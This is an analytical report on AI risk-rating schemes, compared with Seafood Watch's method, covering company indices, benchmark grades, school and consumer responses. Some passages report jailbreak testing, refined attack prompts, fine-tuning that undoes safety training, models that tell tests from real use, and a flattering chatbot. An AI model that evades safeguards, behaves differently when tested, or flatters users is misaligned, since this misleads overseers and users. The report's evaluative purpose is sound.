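Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed. A list of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to misuse them, a risk that a list of overfished species doesn't carry. But a red grade can't put off buyers or embarrass a developer if the tool isn't named. Such grades are mainly useful to governments that want to know how large the problem is.

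RAND had completed the index by January 2026, when Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe presented it at a webinar. RAND considers most existing assessments of this kind too static and is building a replacement that will update continuously. It will give summaries to the public and details to trusted governments. RAND also plans a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its features and how the developer intends to release it. A developer could see before release whether restricting access would lower the estimate. RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

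### Colour zones for general models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, comes closest to a traffic-light rating of general-purpose models. Its technical report of July 2025 sets two thresholds for each type of risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where developers can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they should add protections and control who gets the model. In the red zone, they should suspend developing or releasing it.

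The 2025 report covered seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. No model reached a red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models belonged in yellow. Each risk has its own colour, so a model can be green for one and yellow for another, and nobody has to weigh the risks against each other. An update in February 2026 covered five of the risks, with more complex cyberattack tests, and left out biological and chemical weapons.

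The green results for cyberattacks are badly out of date. The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. The laboratory's first report had come out less than a year earlier. Fish stocks rarely change that much between assessments, so a seafood rater can leave a colour in place for years. The tested models may still deserve their green ratings, but a reader in December 2026 shouldn't assume that current models do.

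### Benchmarks turned into grades

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, so a rater can run the same test on every model and convert the results into grades. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI companies, runs one called AILuminate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AILuminate tests models with prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation, and gives each model one of five grades from Poor to Excellent.

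MLCommons grades a system mostly by comparing how many unsafe answers it gives with how many a reference system gives. The reference is built from smaller models that anyone can download. A system with about as many unsafe answers as the reference gets Good, and one with less than half as many gets Very Good. To get Excellent, a system must give fewer than one unsafe answer per thousand. A system graded Good is therefore about as safe as ordinary models of the time, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

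MLCommons gave a grade of Very Good to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, which it tested with external safety filters. It gave the same grade to Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 4, which it tested in a separate group without filters. Grades aren't comparable between the two groups because the test conditions differed. All these models are several generations old.

MLCommons also tests how models respond to jailbreaking, in which users word prompts to get around a model's safeguards. In a trial version of this test, nearly every system scored lower under attack, some by a whole grade or more. MLCommons identified the models in the trial only by number, so buyers can't look up how well a named system resists attack, though they can look up how it behaves with ordinary users.

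RiskRubric, which launched in September 2025, gives models letter grades from A to F. It scores each model out of 100 in six areas: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, set it up with companies that sell AI security products and testing, including Noma Security, Harmonic Security and Haize Labs. A poor grade may persuade a customer to buy protection from one of these companies, so they have a financial interest in some models scoring badly. The grades may still be accurate, and security companies know how to attack a model, but outsiders should be able to rerun the tests before they rely on the grades.

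As with crash ratings, a benchmark grade becomes less useful when most products do well. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, another set of safety tests. A rater that set the threshold for green at 0.90 would rate nearly all of them green. The AI Safety Index also uses HELM Safety as one of its indicators on current harms, so the two raters' results aren't fully independent.

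### Why one developer gets different grades

Eight developers appear in both company ratings:

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 35 |
| Google | C (2.01) | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 31 |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 18 |

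The two ratings put these companies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. They probably agree partly because both reward companies for publishing information, in the safety experts' case because they can't give much credit for work they can't see.

DeepSeek is the main exception. It scored almost as high as OpenAI for transparency but got an F for safety. According to the breakdown in Stanford HAI's report, DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its model. It earned 3 of 4 points for basic facts such as the model's size and design, and 4 of 9 for computing power and its environmental impact, while OpenAI earned none in either category. OpenAI disclosed more about risks, where it earned 3 of 5 points to DeepSeek's 1, and about measures to reduce them, where it earned 9 of 10 to DeepSeek's 1. The Transparency Index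 gives a point for either kind of disclosure, while the safety experts care mostly about risks and how companies reduce them.

Mistral's two results differ more. Mistral Large got Very Good on AILuminate, but the company came last in the AI Safety Index, with an F in every domain except information sharing. AILuminate measures how a system responds to dangerous requests, and Mistral Large had external filters. The Index's safety experts also looked for a published safety framework, outside testing and whistleblower protection, which filters can't provide. Mistral has no published framework, so it could hardly have passed the domain on safety frameworks, however well its models behaved.

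But the different criteria don't fully explain the disagreement. The experts also considered benchmarks and found Mistral's results weak, but they looked at a newer flagship model and a different set of tests. A company that advertised its Very Good rating in 2026 would be accurately describing an old model with filters, and a customer running a newer model without filters would learn little from it.

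The raters also choose different companies. The three companies that scored highest for transparency, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, have no grade in the AI Safety Index because the institute focuses on developers of the most capable models. IBM's model may pose less risk than Anthropic's because it can do less, but neither company rating directly measures that difference in risk.

Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index because of its testing, research and published policies, but it would probably get a very different result from a rater that graded capability alone. It built Mythos, which is unusually good at breaking into computers, and RAND's method would count that kind of ability against a tool. Both results could be right, because the index measures how carefully a company works, while RAND's method measures how much damage a model could do if misused. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school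 would learn more from Common Sense Media than from either.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What it grades | Who grades | Criteria | How scores combine | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute: AI Safety Index | 9 companies | 7 outside experts | 37 indicators in 6 domains | Average of experts' grades, then of domains | July 2026: best grade C+, three Fs |
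| Wan and colleagues: Transparency Index | 13 companies and their flagship models | University researchers | 100 indicators of disclosure | One point each, added up | December 2025: average 41, range 14 to 95 |
| Common Sense Media: risk assessments | Products used by children and teenagers | Staff and expert advisers | 8 principles, plus Red Lines | Lookup table and judgement; severe harm can decide the result | Separate rating for each product |
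| RAND and Centre for Long-Term Resilience: risk index | 57 biological AI tools, unnamed | Researchers at both bodies | Capability for misuse, maturity, availability | One colour per tool | By January 2026: 13 red, 15 amber |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory: risk zones | General-purpose models | The laboratory's researchers | 7 risks in 2025, 5 in 2026 | Separate colour for each risk | July 2025: no reds; updated February 2026 |
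| MLCommons: AILuminate | Models, with or without filters | Industry consortium | 12 hazard categories | Unsafe answers compared with a reference; five grades | Version 1.0: several older systems Very Good |
| RiskRubric | Models | Industry association and security companies | 6 areas | Scores out of 100, converted to A to F | Launched September 2025 |

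## What would the seafood method look like applied to AI models?

Earlier proposals for a public AI label borrowed from film ratings and appliance labels. ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, published a plan based on the film ratings that American studios devised in the 1960s. Developers would volunteer their systems for independent testing and earn labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". A council of developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics would govern the scheme, and state attorneys general could pursue companies that misrepresented their ratings. According to TechTarget's *AI systems need Energy Star-like rating, says policy expert*, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wanted a rating similar to Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances, to show consumers whether an AI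 system met federal standards.

The seafood method rates harm to others and doesn't need producers to volunteer. Both features would suit AI, because much of the harm from AI, like the harm from fishing, falls on people other than the buyer, and a developer that expected a bad result could stay out of a voluntary scheme. Film ratings and energy labels cover effects closer to home, such as what parents' own children will see or how much electricity a buyer will use. An AI version could keep the seafood formula and most of the rules, but it would need new criteria and a new unit of assessment.

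### One model in one form of access

The closest AI equivalent of a Seafood Watch listing is one model offered in one form by one developer. The form matters, much as fishing gear does in seafood ratings, because a developer can offer the same model behind filters or as a free download.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Broader online access followed, and the weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. A rater would grade the partner-only, online and downloadable forms separately, and a green rating for the online form would be poor evidence about the risk of the downloadable one. The framework was written by staff at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models,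 so the example is partly the company's account of its own release.

Even a small change can create a new unit to rate. Under the MLCommons benchmark's rules, described in *AILuminate* (2025), a tested system counts as untested once someone adds a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model. A bank that built its own assistant on a green-rated model would therefore have an unrated product. Raters could not grade every such combination, so they would have to start with the most widely used, as Seafood Watch starts with the seafood Americans eat most.

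A unit this narrow can miss risks inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how its staff use unreleased models and how well it guards against theft. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters. The rater could assess these risks as part of the developer's risk management and give all of that developer's models the same score in that category.

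### The four criteria

| AI criterion | Seafood counterpart | What the rater would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse still possible with safeguards on | State of the target species | Dangerous capabilities, and how well safeguards hold up under attack |
| Harm in ordinary use | Other species in the catch | Failures that hurt people who aren't trying to misuse the model |
| The developer's risk management | Management of the fishery | Testing, release rules, security and response to incidents |
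| Reach and reversibility of release | Seabed and ecosystem | Who can get the model, and whether the developer can withdraw it |

The scale and colour thresholds would stay the same as for fish. If a model could, despite its safeguards, guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, a rater might give it a critical score, which would make its overall rating red.

To score misuse, it would make more sense to use the higher of a model's capability and safeguard scores than their geometric mean, which is how Seafood Watch combines abundance and fishing mortality. Either weak capabilities or strong safeguards can be enough to prevent serious misuse. With the geometric mean, a model too weak to help an attacker (5) and with no safeguards (1) would score √(5 × 1) = 2.24, which is barely yellow, although nobody could do much damage with it.

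Safeguards are hard to score because attackers adapt. *AILuminate* reports an early experiment in which the testing company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of refinement. A fixed list of prompts would have made the same safeguards look much stronger.

For a downloadable model, the rater would have to alter the model as an attacker might, and grade the worst version. Tse and colleagues explain that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Researchers have also retrained models on as few as ten unrelated examples and recovered dangerous knowledge that leading methods were supposed to have erased. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never had. But a user can still look up the missing information and give it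 to the model.

Harm in ordinary use resembles bycatch, since nobody intends it. Counting only the lowest score, as Seafood Watch does for bycatch, would change some AI grades considerably. AILuminate spreads its prompts evenly over 12 hazard categories and bases its overall grade on all the answers together. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 6% of the prompts about self-harm and to none in the other eleven categories. Its overall rate of unsafe answers is 0.5%. If the reference system it is compared with has a rate of 1% in every category, it gets Very Good overall and Poor on self-harm. MLCommons publishes both grades, but under the Seafood Watch rule only the Poor grade would count.

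Scoring risk management may work better for AI than for fish, at least for a rater that wants to change producers. Governments usually manage fisheries, so a single crew can do little to improve its management score, whereas an AI developer controls its own testing and release rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gives each developer's framework percentage scores on weighted items. One developer got 9% for its method of modelling risks. That included 0% for updating its risk models with the results of red teaming, in which testers attack an AI model, because its framework didn't mention doing so.

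Weighted percentages let a high score on one item offset a low score on another. The seafood management table is stricter, because ineffective enforcement caps the score at 2, however good the data. Under an equivalent AI rule, a company with excellent tests would still be rated red on this criterion if its managers could ignore the results.

### An invented model in two forms

Suppose a developer offers the same model as a filtered online service and as a free download. The scores in this example are invented.

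| Form | Misuse | Ordinary harm | Risk management | Reach | Final score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service with filters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.72 | Green |
| Download | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.38 | Red |
| Download with slightly less potential for misuse | 2.3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.46 | Yellow |

The online service's final score is (4 × 4 × 4 × 3)^(1/4) = 3.72. No criterion is red, and misuse and risk management are both green, so the service also meets the extra condition for a green rating.

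The download scores (2 × 4 × 4 × 1)^(1/4) = 2.38. That score alone would earn a yellow rating, but misuse and reach are both red, so the overall rating is red. If the developer had filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, the misuse score might have been 2.3. The final score would have risen only to 2.46, but the rating would be yellow because only one criterion would still be red.

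Current tests are probably too imprecise to distinguish a score of 2 from one of 2.3. *AILuminate* acknowledges that the margin of error for one system can span several grades, mainly because the software that judges the answers makes mistakes. A rater could publish a range for each score and change a colour only when the whole range crossed the threshold.

The two red scores also have the same cause, the published weights, just as the two reds for Canadian snow crab shared a cause. Counting both seems fair for a dangerous model, because a developer that discovers a new kind of misuse after releasing the weights can no longer stop it.

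But a score of 1 for every download would be too harsh on harmless models. A small translation model with 5s on the other three criteria would have a final score of 3.34, but its one red criterion would keep it yellow. Tse and colleagues put a full open release in their green zone if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed the model's protections. A rater could do the same by adapting the seafood habitat table, in which a trawl scores 2 on mud and 0 on deep-sea coral. The form of access would replace the gear, and the model's capabilities would replace the seabed.

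### Fixed thresholds or comparison with rivals

Seafood Watch grades a stock regardless of how other fisheries are doing, but most MLCommons grades depend on a reference system. According to *AILuminate*, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

The reference should improve over time, which would raise the standard without anyone having to rewrite it. But a system's grade can then fall even if the system hasn't changed. For example, a system that gives unsafe answers to 0.8% of prompts is rated Good when the reference rate is 1%, but only Fair if that rate later falls to 0.4%.

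Grading models against their rivals is more dangerous for serious misuse than for ordinary harm. If every leading model became better at helping attackers, their grades could stay the same while the danger grew. A rater should probably use fixed thresholds for serious misuse and keep comparisons for ordinary harm, where buyers mainly want to know which available product is safest.

Raters still have a reasonable case for considering what else is available. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Seafood Watch makes a similar allowance for a fishery that causes only a small share of the deaths in an overstretched whale or dolphin population. But if raters excused each new model because it was only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk could grow a great deal. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers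 to review the cumulative trend.

They would also let thresholds depend on how well society can defend itself. If hospitals and power companies repaired their software faster, the same hacking skill would do less damage, and a model could move from red to yellow without any work by its developer. They want stricter thresholds for downloadable models than for models offered as online services, because the developer can't monitor users or block abusive accounts after publishing the weights.

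### One colour or one for each risk

In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) decided against giving each product a single score. They argued that without data on actual harm, any score would depend on the profiler's own view of which risks matter most. They work for Credo AI, a company that helps organisations manage AI risks, and profiled five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. Each profile has a table showing whether each of nine types of risk, such as security, privacy and bias, applies to the product and whether the developer has done anything about it. They acknowledged that this yes-or-no table can make a remote danger look as important as a common one.

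Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also kept the risks separate. Its summary table gives one zone per test for all 18 models together, so a buyer can't use it to look up a particular model's colour. The February 2026 update (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) left the zones out of the summary table.

A single colour is easier to use. MLCommons chose to give an overall grade because people without technical training have to decide whether to buy or release a system. An overall colour also makes it harder to ignore harm to strangers. A company choosing a customer-service model cares how the model behaves in ordinary use, but may care much less whether it helps someone attack a hospital. If the rater published only separate colours, that company could check the one for harm in ordinary use and ignore the rest.

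The best solution may be to show an overall colour with the four criterion colours underneath, since Seafood Watch already works out a colour for each criterion. A school could then give most weight to ordinary harm, and a government could give most weight to misuse, without either inventing its own rating.

### When the developer discloses nothing

Outsiders can test a public model for misuse and ordinary harm, and see how the developer has released it. But they can't see much of the developer's risk management unless the developer publishes documents or gives them access, so the rater needs a rule for rating developers that do neither.

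An AI guide could borrow one of the two scores that Seafood Watch gives unassessed stocks, 1 or 2.33. If the developer in the example disclosed nothing about its risk management and the rater used 2.33, the online service would score (4 × 4 × 2.33 × 3)^(1/4) = 3.25 and stay green. If the developer published its practices and they deserved only a 2, the service would score 3.13 and be rated yellow. With a default of 2.33, a developer whose practices deserved a lower score would get a better result by not disclosing them.

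If silence scored 1, the service would drop to 2.63 and be rated yellow, so the company would gain nothing by hiding practices that deserved a 2. This rule could be hard on a small developer that can't afford to document everything. The rater could apply it only to the most capable models, where poor management could do the most damage, and score silence at 2.33 for the rest.

### When a colour expires

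Seafood Watch can give a stock a score of 3.67 for abundance using an assessment up to ten years old. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The market also changes quickly. None of the 18 models the Shanghai laboratory tested for its July 2025 report was among the 13 in its update seven months later.

A rating needs more than a date, because a developer can change an online model the next day. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would review slow-changing matters such as company governance periodically, check again after major releases or serious incidents, and use automatic monitoring for things that change quickly. Tse and colleagues list changes that should lead to a new test, including new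 training data, new tools for the model and a new form of release.

A lapsed green rating could turn grey, meaning "not currently rated", until the rater had repeated the affected tests. Otherwise, the developer could sell a changed model under a rating based on an old test. Downloaded weights are easier to rate in one respect, because the file never changes. But people can find better ways to attack or retrain the model, so its misuse score would still need regular review.

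### Who could do the rating

Government scientists survey many fish stocks and publish the results, but the most revealing evidence about an AI model often belongs to the company selling it. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Even a rater that runs its own tests can't be sure of the results because, according to Tse and colleagues, advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

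Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an auditor could check. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. The top two aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. A rater could print the level beside the colour, so that buyers could tell a green rating based on public documents from one based on an inspection.

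Relying on developers for access can compromise a rater's independence. Developers currently have a lot of say over when assessments that use confidential information take place, what they cover and what is published. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, describes outside assessment as a complement to the companies' own, to be used "where appropriate". A company could deny access to a rater that gave it a red rating. To protect its independence, the rater could base the colour on evidence it can get without permission, and use inside access only to raise the level of assurance or correct mistakes.

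Letting companies rate themselves instead has obvious problems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised companies because they "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Sherman and Eisenberg found in their own profiles that an independent profiler is less likely to leave out embarrassing facts, but that the developer knows about risks and test results that outsiders may miss.

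A rater also needs money. If each company paid for its own rating, it could look for a lenient rater. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring raters to disclose their financial ties and imposing a waiting period on staff who move between auditors and AI companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from more auditing, but the rules would restrict those organisations too.

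Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members. A shared fund would stop a company from withdrawing its fee after a bad grade, but the industry could still cut the budget, so some of the money would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from foundations or from insurers that would pay for damage caused by AI models. Funding can also affect which models get a grade. MLCommons let companies that sponsored AILuminate choose whether to be in its first results. A rater that wanted to publish red ratings couldn't offer that choice.

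### When a company sues

An AI rating would name one company's product, so the group rule that protected the aquarium in the lobster case wouldn't protect the rater. The rater can't count on the aquarium's scientific opinion defence either. The trial court rejected that argument, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and the appeal was decided on the group rule.

A company could also sue for product disparagement, which concerns false statements about goods rather than about the people who sell them. Turley recalls the Texas cattlemen who sued Oprah Winfrey after her 1996 television programme on mad cow disease. Cattle prices fell from about $61.90 per hundredweight the week before the programme to as low as the mid-$50s afterwards. The jury sided with Winfrey, but a small non-profit might not survive the cost of a trial even if it won.

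In 2021, a French trade body for makers of cured meat took legal action against Yuka, an app that rates food and cosmetics, for giving red flags to products containing nitrites and nitrates, Sifted reports. Some other companies changed their recipes in response to Yuka's ratings. An organization that rates AI models should expect both reactions, and would need a legal budget before it published its first red rating.

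The rater's best protection is probably to publish its criteria, its evidence and the reasons for each score. It should also let the company correct factual errors before publication. But it can't publish everything. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises a Canadian proposal under which evaluators would share their methods but withhold sensitive details of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. A red rating for serious misuse might be the hardest to defend in public, because the strongest evidence for it could also help an attacker.

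## Do people and organisations choose AI by its risk rating?

In experiments, people often say they would trust a better-rated AI product more and pay extra for it. There is much less evidence that they do this when choosing real products. Some customers turned away from AI products in 2026, including ChatGPT users angry about a military contract and school districts worried about students' learning, but none of these cases clearly began with a published rating.

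### Labels in experiments

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to judge an imaginary smart fridge and an imaginary voice assistant. Labels rated each product's data security and privacy as low, medium or high. People trusted the products more with each higher rating, and said they would pay extra for the better label. They trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with a medium label, so a developer with poor practices has a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

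Answers from people who spend no money are weak evidence of what they would buy. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) had to bid for a privacy label on a personalised AI service. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose to use the service bid more than that. But this label guaranteed that no data would leak, which real labels can rarely do. It also protected the person who paid for it, whereas much of the harm covered by an AI risk rating would fall on strangers.

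Certification had almost no effect in another experiment. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. Some were told nothing about the quality of the bank's automated adviser. Others were told that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, or that a mathematical proof showed it would take account of their preferences. A comparison group got a certified human adviser. Trust and the amounts invested hardly differed between the groups. Trust changed substantially once people were told whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

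The studies' designs may explain part of the difference. Pfeuffer showed everyone all three levels, while each person in the banking experiment saw only one adviser. A good label probably means more beside a bad one. Shoppers at a fish counter can compare green, yellow and red fillets, but someone who opens a chatbot usually sees no alternatives. Labels may also work best on products people are unsure about. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier studies of AI trust labels, and a theory that the labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems.

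A label can improve people's impression of a product without changing their decisions. For *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it didn't significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios.

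*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a working chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Some saw no label, some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a fuller warning, such as one saying that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Participants couldn't switch to a different chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have led them to choose another.

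Researchers at Rice University and the University of Notre Dame plan to test by the end of 2027 how people choose between AI assistants. Their registered study, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, varies the provider, abilities and price, but it too will record what people say they would choose rather than what they actually choose.

### Concern and use

Many people who worry about AI products still buy them or consider buying them. In December 2025 the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged 8 or under for Common Sense Media. More than eight in ten were concerned about AI toys collecting their children's personal information, yet nearly half had bought such a toy or considered doing so. More than a quarter of all parents must therefore have been concerned and still bought or considered one, even if every unconcerned parent had done the same.

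Common Sense Media (2026) reports that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026 used AI, and that more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. Parents who have never raised the subject are unlikely to be checking ratings. They may still want somebody to deal with the risks, since three in four parents and three in four children in another Common Sense Media poll supported government oversight of AI.

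### Leaving ChatGPT over a Pentagon contract

Ethical objections can make people switch chatbots quickly. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused a partnership with the Pentagon, and OpenAI took its place in a deal worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. On Saturday 28 February, almost four times as many Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app as on the day before. These figures come from Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published by the app-data company Sensor Tower:

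| US app figures, change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue had risen by 28% and then 25% on the two days around the announcements, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

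ChatGPT lost far less of its audience than the uninstall figure suggests. Part of the weekend fall in daily users may have been routine, because usage was only 2% lower than in the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily users in the United States rose by 12% on the Friday, for a total of about 27% over the three days. If the same ratio held in the United States, that increase equalled less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's audience. A rater could therefore help a small competitor a great deal without taking many customers from the market leader.

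The trigger was a news story about a choice each company had made, and none of these accounts mentions a safety rating. The AI Safety Index includes military use among its indicators, but the edition covering these events came out in July, more than four months later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday. Users left those reviews in anger after the event, whereas a risk rating is meant to inform people before they choose.

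These numbers also cover only the first few days. They can't show how many people stayed with Claude, or how many kept using both.

### What schools allow

Common Sense Media writes its ratings partly for schools, which choose software for large numbers of children. But a school's choice can conflict with the ratings. ABC Unified, a district with 18,000 students near Los Angeles, allows Google's Gemini from grade 7 and blocks ChatGPT, according to LA School Report. Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media* reports that Common Sense Media once rated ChatGPT Moderate risk and the teen version of Gemini High risk. The district may have chosen before that rating or for other reasons, such as privacy terms. Schools also get a separate version of Gemini.

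In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Gemini K–12, the edition for American schools, High risk. By September it was the only chatbot available to school students of all ages, according to Education Week (2026). Robbie Torney, who runs the assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, complained that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". One district, Plymouth, turned Gemini off because its teachers hadn't been trained to use it. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default, and administrators can turn it on only for students aged 13 or over.

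Families can't always choose an AI model that has a good risk rating. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported that Common Sense Media had rated Claude "minimal risk", but Anthropic doesn't let minors use it.

On 15 July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) gave Google Search's AI features its worst rating, Unacceptable, after more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The AI answers missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, and the search engine's AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments the researchers gave it. This rating was even harder for buyers to act on, because neither schools nor parents could turn the features off at the time. Teachers could still change what they recommended, and Education Week reports that Common Sense Media advised elementary schools to steer children away from Google for research and towards databases vetted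 by librarians.

Some large school districts did restrict AI that autumn. Los Angeles, which teaches half a million students, introduced restrictions in September, and New York City has a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools that students use directly. Los Angeles later blocked Google's AI search answers without formally announcing it, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

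Some of the blocking started before the July rating. Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* that Niles, a Michigan district, published a browser tool early in 2026 that hides Google's AI answers. Securly, which sells web filters to schools, had been working on AI filters for about two years. Los Angeles told Rubin that it would keep evaluating whether digital tools "support student learning", a broader test than a safety grade. The rating may have strengthened the case for restrictions, but to show that it did, we would need board papers that cite it, or a comparison between districts that had read it and similar districts that had not.

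These bans are the closest AI equivalent of Whole Foods dropping red-rated fish, since students no longer face the choice. But a supermarket can replace a fish with another species, whereas Google said in November that schools that block its AI would also lose its search engine. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) quotes Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, who called this a "cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are considering other search engines. *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (Education Week, 2026) reports that parents in eight states have instead asked a court to order the removal of Gemini from Google's education products.

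Outside school, children can often ignore both the rating and the ban. Common Sense Media rated AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* says most teenagers surveyed had tried one. The survey didn't measure whether the rating had discouraged anyone from using them.

### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

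Large companies often get AI models through a cloud provider, which offers many developers' models in one catalogue. A provider that removed badly rated models could influence developers much as a supermarket chain influences its suppliers. In June 2025 Microsoft said it would add safety to the rankings in its catalogue, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*.

*Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced the ranking, which appeared in a trial version on 20 June. The ranking orders models by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The requests come from HarmBench, a public benchmark covering areas such as cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Customers can also see each model's safety plotted against its quality, and look for the safest model of a given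 quality or the highest-quality model that is safe enough.

Two customers can use the same chart and choose different models, because each sets its own limit. Suppose model A scores 0.86 for quality and answers 12% of harmful requests, while model B scores 0.82 and answers 3%. A customer who wants the safest model with a quality of at least 0.80 would pick B, while one who wants the highest-quality model that answers no more than 15% of harmful requests would pick A.

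In mid-2026 the leaderboards were still a preview that Microsoft didn't recommend for live systems. Microsoft says the HarmBench test uses direct requests, without the tricks attackers use to get around safeguards, and runs with Microsoft's own filters off. The score therefore doesn't measure how a model responds to a determined attack or how it performs behind those filters. Microsoft also warns that no single public benchmark can cover every aspect of safety.

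The leaderboard helps customers compare models, but Microsoft sets no score at which it would remove a model from the catalogue. The opening page shows the three safest models and doesn't warn buyers about the least safe. Yelp's hygiene scores put off more customers when the worst restaurants' pages also carried a warning. Whole Foods made the decision for its customers, while Microsoft leaves it to them. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to keep a popular model on sale, since a customer who can't find it there may move to another cloud provider.

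*Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) presents the service's letter grades as evidence for the security managers who approve or reject models inside a company. At launch, the service covered more than 40 models and updated their grades monthly. A company could easily ban any model graded below a B, but a launch announcement can't show whether companies do.

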